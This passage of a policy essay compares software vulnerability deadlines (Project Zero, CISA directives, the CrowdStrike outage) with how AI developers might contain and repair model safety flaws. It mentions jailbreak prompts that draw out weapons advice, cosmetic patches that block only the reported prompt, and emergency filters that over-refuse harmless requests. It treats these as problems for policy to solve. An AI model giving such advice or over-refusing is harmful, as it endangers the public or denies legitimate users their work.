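Some vendors seem to use most of the time they have. In Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, the 12 Microsoft flaws with a recorded fix took between 75 and 103 days to fix, and seven took more than 90. Adobe's took between 12 and 66 days. Three flaws in BigWave, a component of Google's own Pixel phones, took about 200 days. Project Zero also accepts that some vendors have put its reports ahead of other researchers' reports that had no deadline. A deadline for one class of AI incident could likewise pull engineers away from a worse problem without a deadline.

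Threatening to publish unfixed flaws would be riskier for AI models than for other software. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed software flaw helps attackers little, because they usually need other flaws and a lot of skilled work to turn it into an attack. But anyone could use a published sentence that persuades a model to give weapons advice. A regulator could instead announce that a flaw exists without describing it. Project Zero began doing this in 2025, naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw.

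### The American government's deadlines

Since 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal agencies have to patch each one by its due date. Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) explains that the list is selective because attackers were using fewer than 4% of all known flaws.

Bitsight, a security company, scanned more than a million organisations and found that the median time to fix flaws on CISA's KEV list was 174 days, against 621 for other flaws, according to The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*. Much of that gap may exist because the listed flaws are more urgent. A better comparison is between federal agencies, which had to meet CISA's deadlines, and other organisations. About 40% of other organisations met the deadlines.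 Agencies were 63% more likely to do so, or 56% according to Bitsight's press release, which implies a rate of 62% to 65%. The agencies faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced this system with Directive 26-04, noting that AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and an attack. For each flaw, an agency now considers whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain full control. The agency has three days to fix flaws with the worst combinations of answers, 14 or 60 days for others, and until it next upgrades the system for the least urgent. FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that approves cloud services, requires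 suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

The three-day limit is a poor guide for repairing an AI system because, as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* stresses, it assumes that a patch or other remedy already exists. An agency has to install a fix that another organisation has written and tested, but an AI developer would have to create the fix itself. Project Zero's 90-day deadline is the closer comparison, and even that was too short for some deep flaws. Google extended it to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. A fault that arises from a model's training may be more like those than like an ordinary programming error.

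### Patches that don't work

Vendors can meet a deadline with a bad patch. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) examined 24 previously unknown flaws that attackers used that year and found that six were closely related to flaws already made public. Vendors had often blocked only the route shown in the original report. In September 2019, for instance, Microsoft patched a flaw in Internet Explorer, but the demonstration attack still worked. Microsoft issued another patch in November, and by January 2020 attackers were using a variant that differed only in how it named its inputs. An AI developer that blocks only the reported prompt may be making the same mistake rather than pretending to comply.

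Ordinary bug fixes fail quite often as well. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues found that 15% to 24% of the fixes they sampled from large operating systems were faulty in ways that affected users. More than a quarter of the bad fixes came from programmers who had never worked on the relevant files. A short deadline could plausibly raise that share, since the person who knows the code may be away.

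Neither study shows that deadlines cause bad patches, because neither compared patches written under different limits. Project Zero still worried that its emphasis on speed might encourage vendors to go on "papering over the cracks" (Willis, 2020). The team had been publishing some flaws as soon as a patch appeared, so a vendor that finished early gained nothing. It changed the policy to keep details private for the full 90 days by default, which gave vendors time to look for variants. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models the same problem, letting the length of the protected period affect both the speed and the quality of a vendor's patch.

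The best-known failure of a fast update came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed machines could not easily download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. The company used this update channel to respond quickly to new kinds of attack, not to meet a legal deadline, and it had not been releasing such updates gradually.

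An AI developer can reverse a bad filter more easily, because the filter runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can also try the filter on a small share of traffic first. In the earlier example, 1% of requests for one hour is about 42,000. The emergency filter would wrongly block about 200 of them, enough to reveal the over-refusal. But that sample would contain fewer than one dangerous request on average, so the trial could not show whether the filter stops them. Engineers would have to test that separately with dangerous requests they write themselves.

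AI has also made flaws much easier to find, and repairs have not kept up. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. The share they left untouched rose from 12% to 16%. Security teams dealt with the flaws they reached about as quickly as before, but their workload had grown by 78%. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) also finds that faster disclosure does not necessarily lead to faster repair, although regulated sectors such as healthcare repaired critical flaws sooner than others.

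The result resembles the case of the thousand complaints and the staff who can read only 300. A deadline can move one repair ahead of others, but short deadlines on every repair give none of them priority. Sistany adds that teams tend to do the easiest repairs first, so deep design faults make up a disproportionate share of what remains. Developers who receive many AI-generated reports about their models may likewise block many individual prompts without fixing the underlying fault.

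### Separate deadlines for containment and repair

A law could set a short deadline for containment and a longer one for a tested patch. OpenAI and Google both voluntarily worked in roughly this way. In the Grok case, a containment deadline would have helped only if someone had checked whether X's first restriction worked.

CISA's guidance to agencies separates the steps in a similar way. For the most urgent flaws, staff should work out within two hours whether someone may have used the flaw to get in, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. They should then preserve evidence before applying patches, begin containment within 6 to 24 hours, and write a report on what happened within 48 to 72 hours. Taking a machine off the internet can also move a flaw into a category with a longer deadline, so containing the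 danger can give an agency more time to repair the flaw.

That last feature would suit AI models. A developer that switched off a dangerous function within a day could get, say, 60 or 90 days to produce a tested repair, while one that left the function running would get much less time. Developers would then have a reason to contain the danger even when they disagreed with the regulator about the cause. They could also choose the narrowest restriction that worked, which they are better able to identify than an official is.

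The main objection to temporary restrictions is that they tend to last. Google had hoped Gemini's pause would take weeks, but it lasted about six months. Sistany observes that a postponed software repair goes back in the queue behind newer work and is rarely reconsidered, so the delay becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Still, a temporary measure is sometimes the only option. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) concerns industrial control systems, whose operators may have to rely on workarounds because patching would interrupt production.

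How long an AI restriction lasts probably depends on who misses the blocked function. If the restriction drives away subscribers, the company will work hard to restore the function. If a filter mainly inconveniences a few thousand toxicologists, the company has little commercial reason to spend a month refining it, and leaving it alone carries no risk of a fine. The law could require the company to renew the restriction every month or so, stating how many harmless requests it blocks, what repair is under way and why a narrower restriction would not work. Independent testers could check the number of blocked requests using a sample of harmless ones. This would be safer than making the restriction expire after a fixed time, which would be reckless if the fault were still there.

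The repair deadline also needs protection against cosmetic patches. When a vendor's fix turns out to be incomplete, Project Zero adds the details to the original report and does not grant a new deadline. An AI regulator could test each repair with reworded versions of the original prompt and likewise keep the original deadline if the repair fails. If each failed patch restarted the 90 days, developers would have a reason to submit cosmetic ones.
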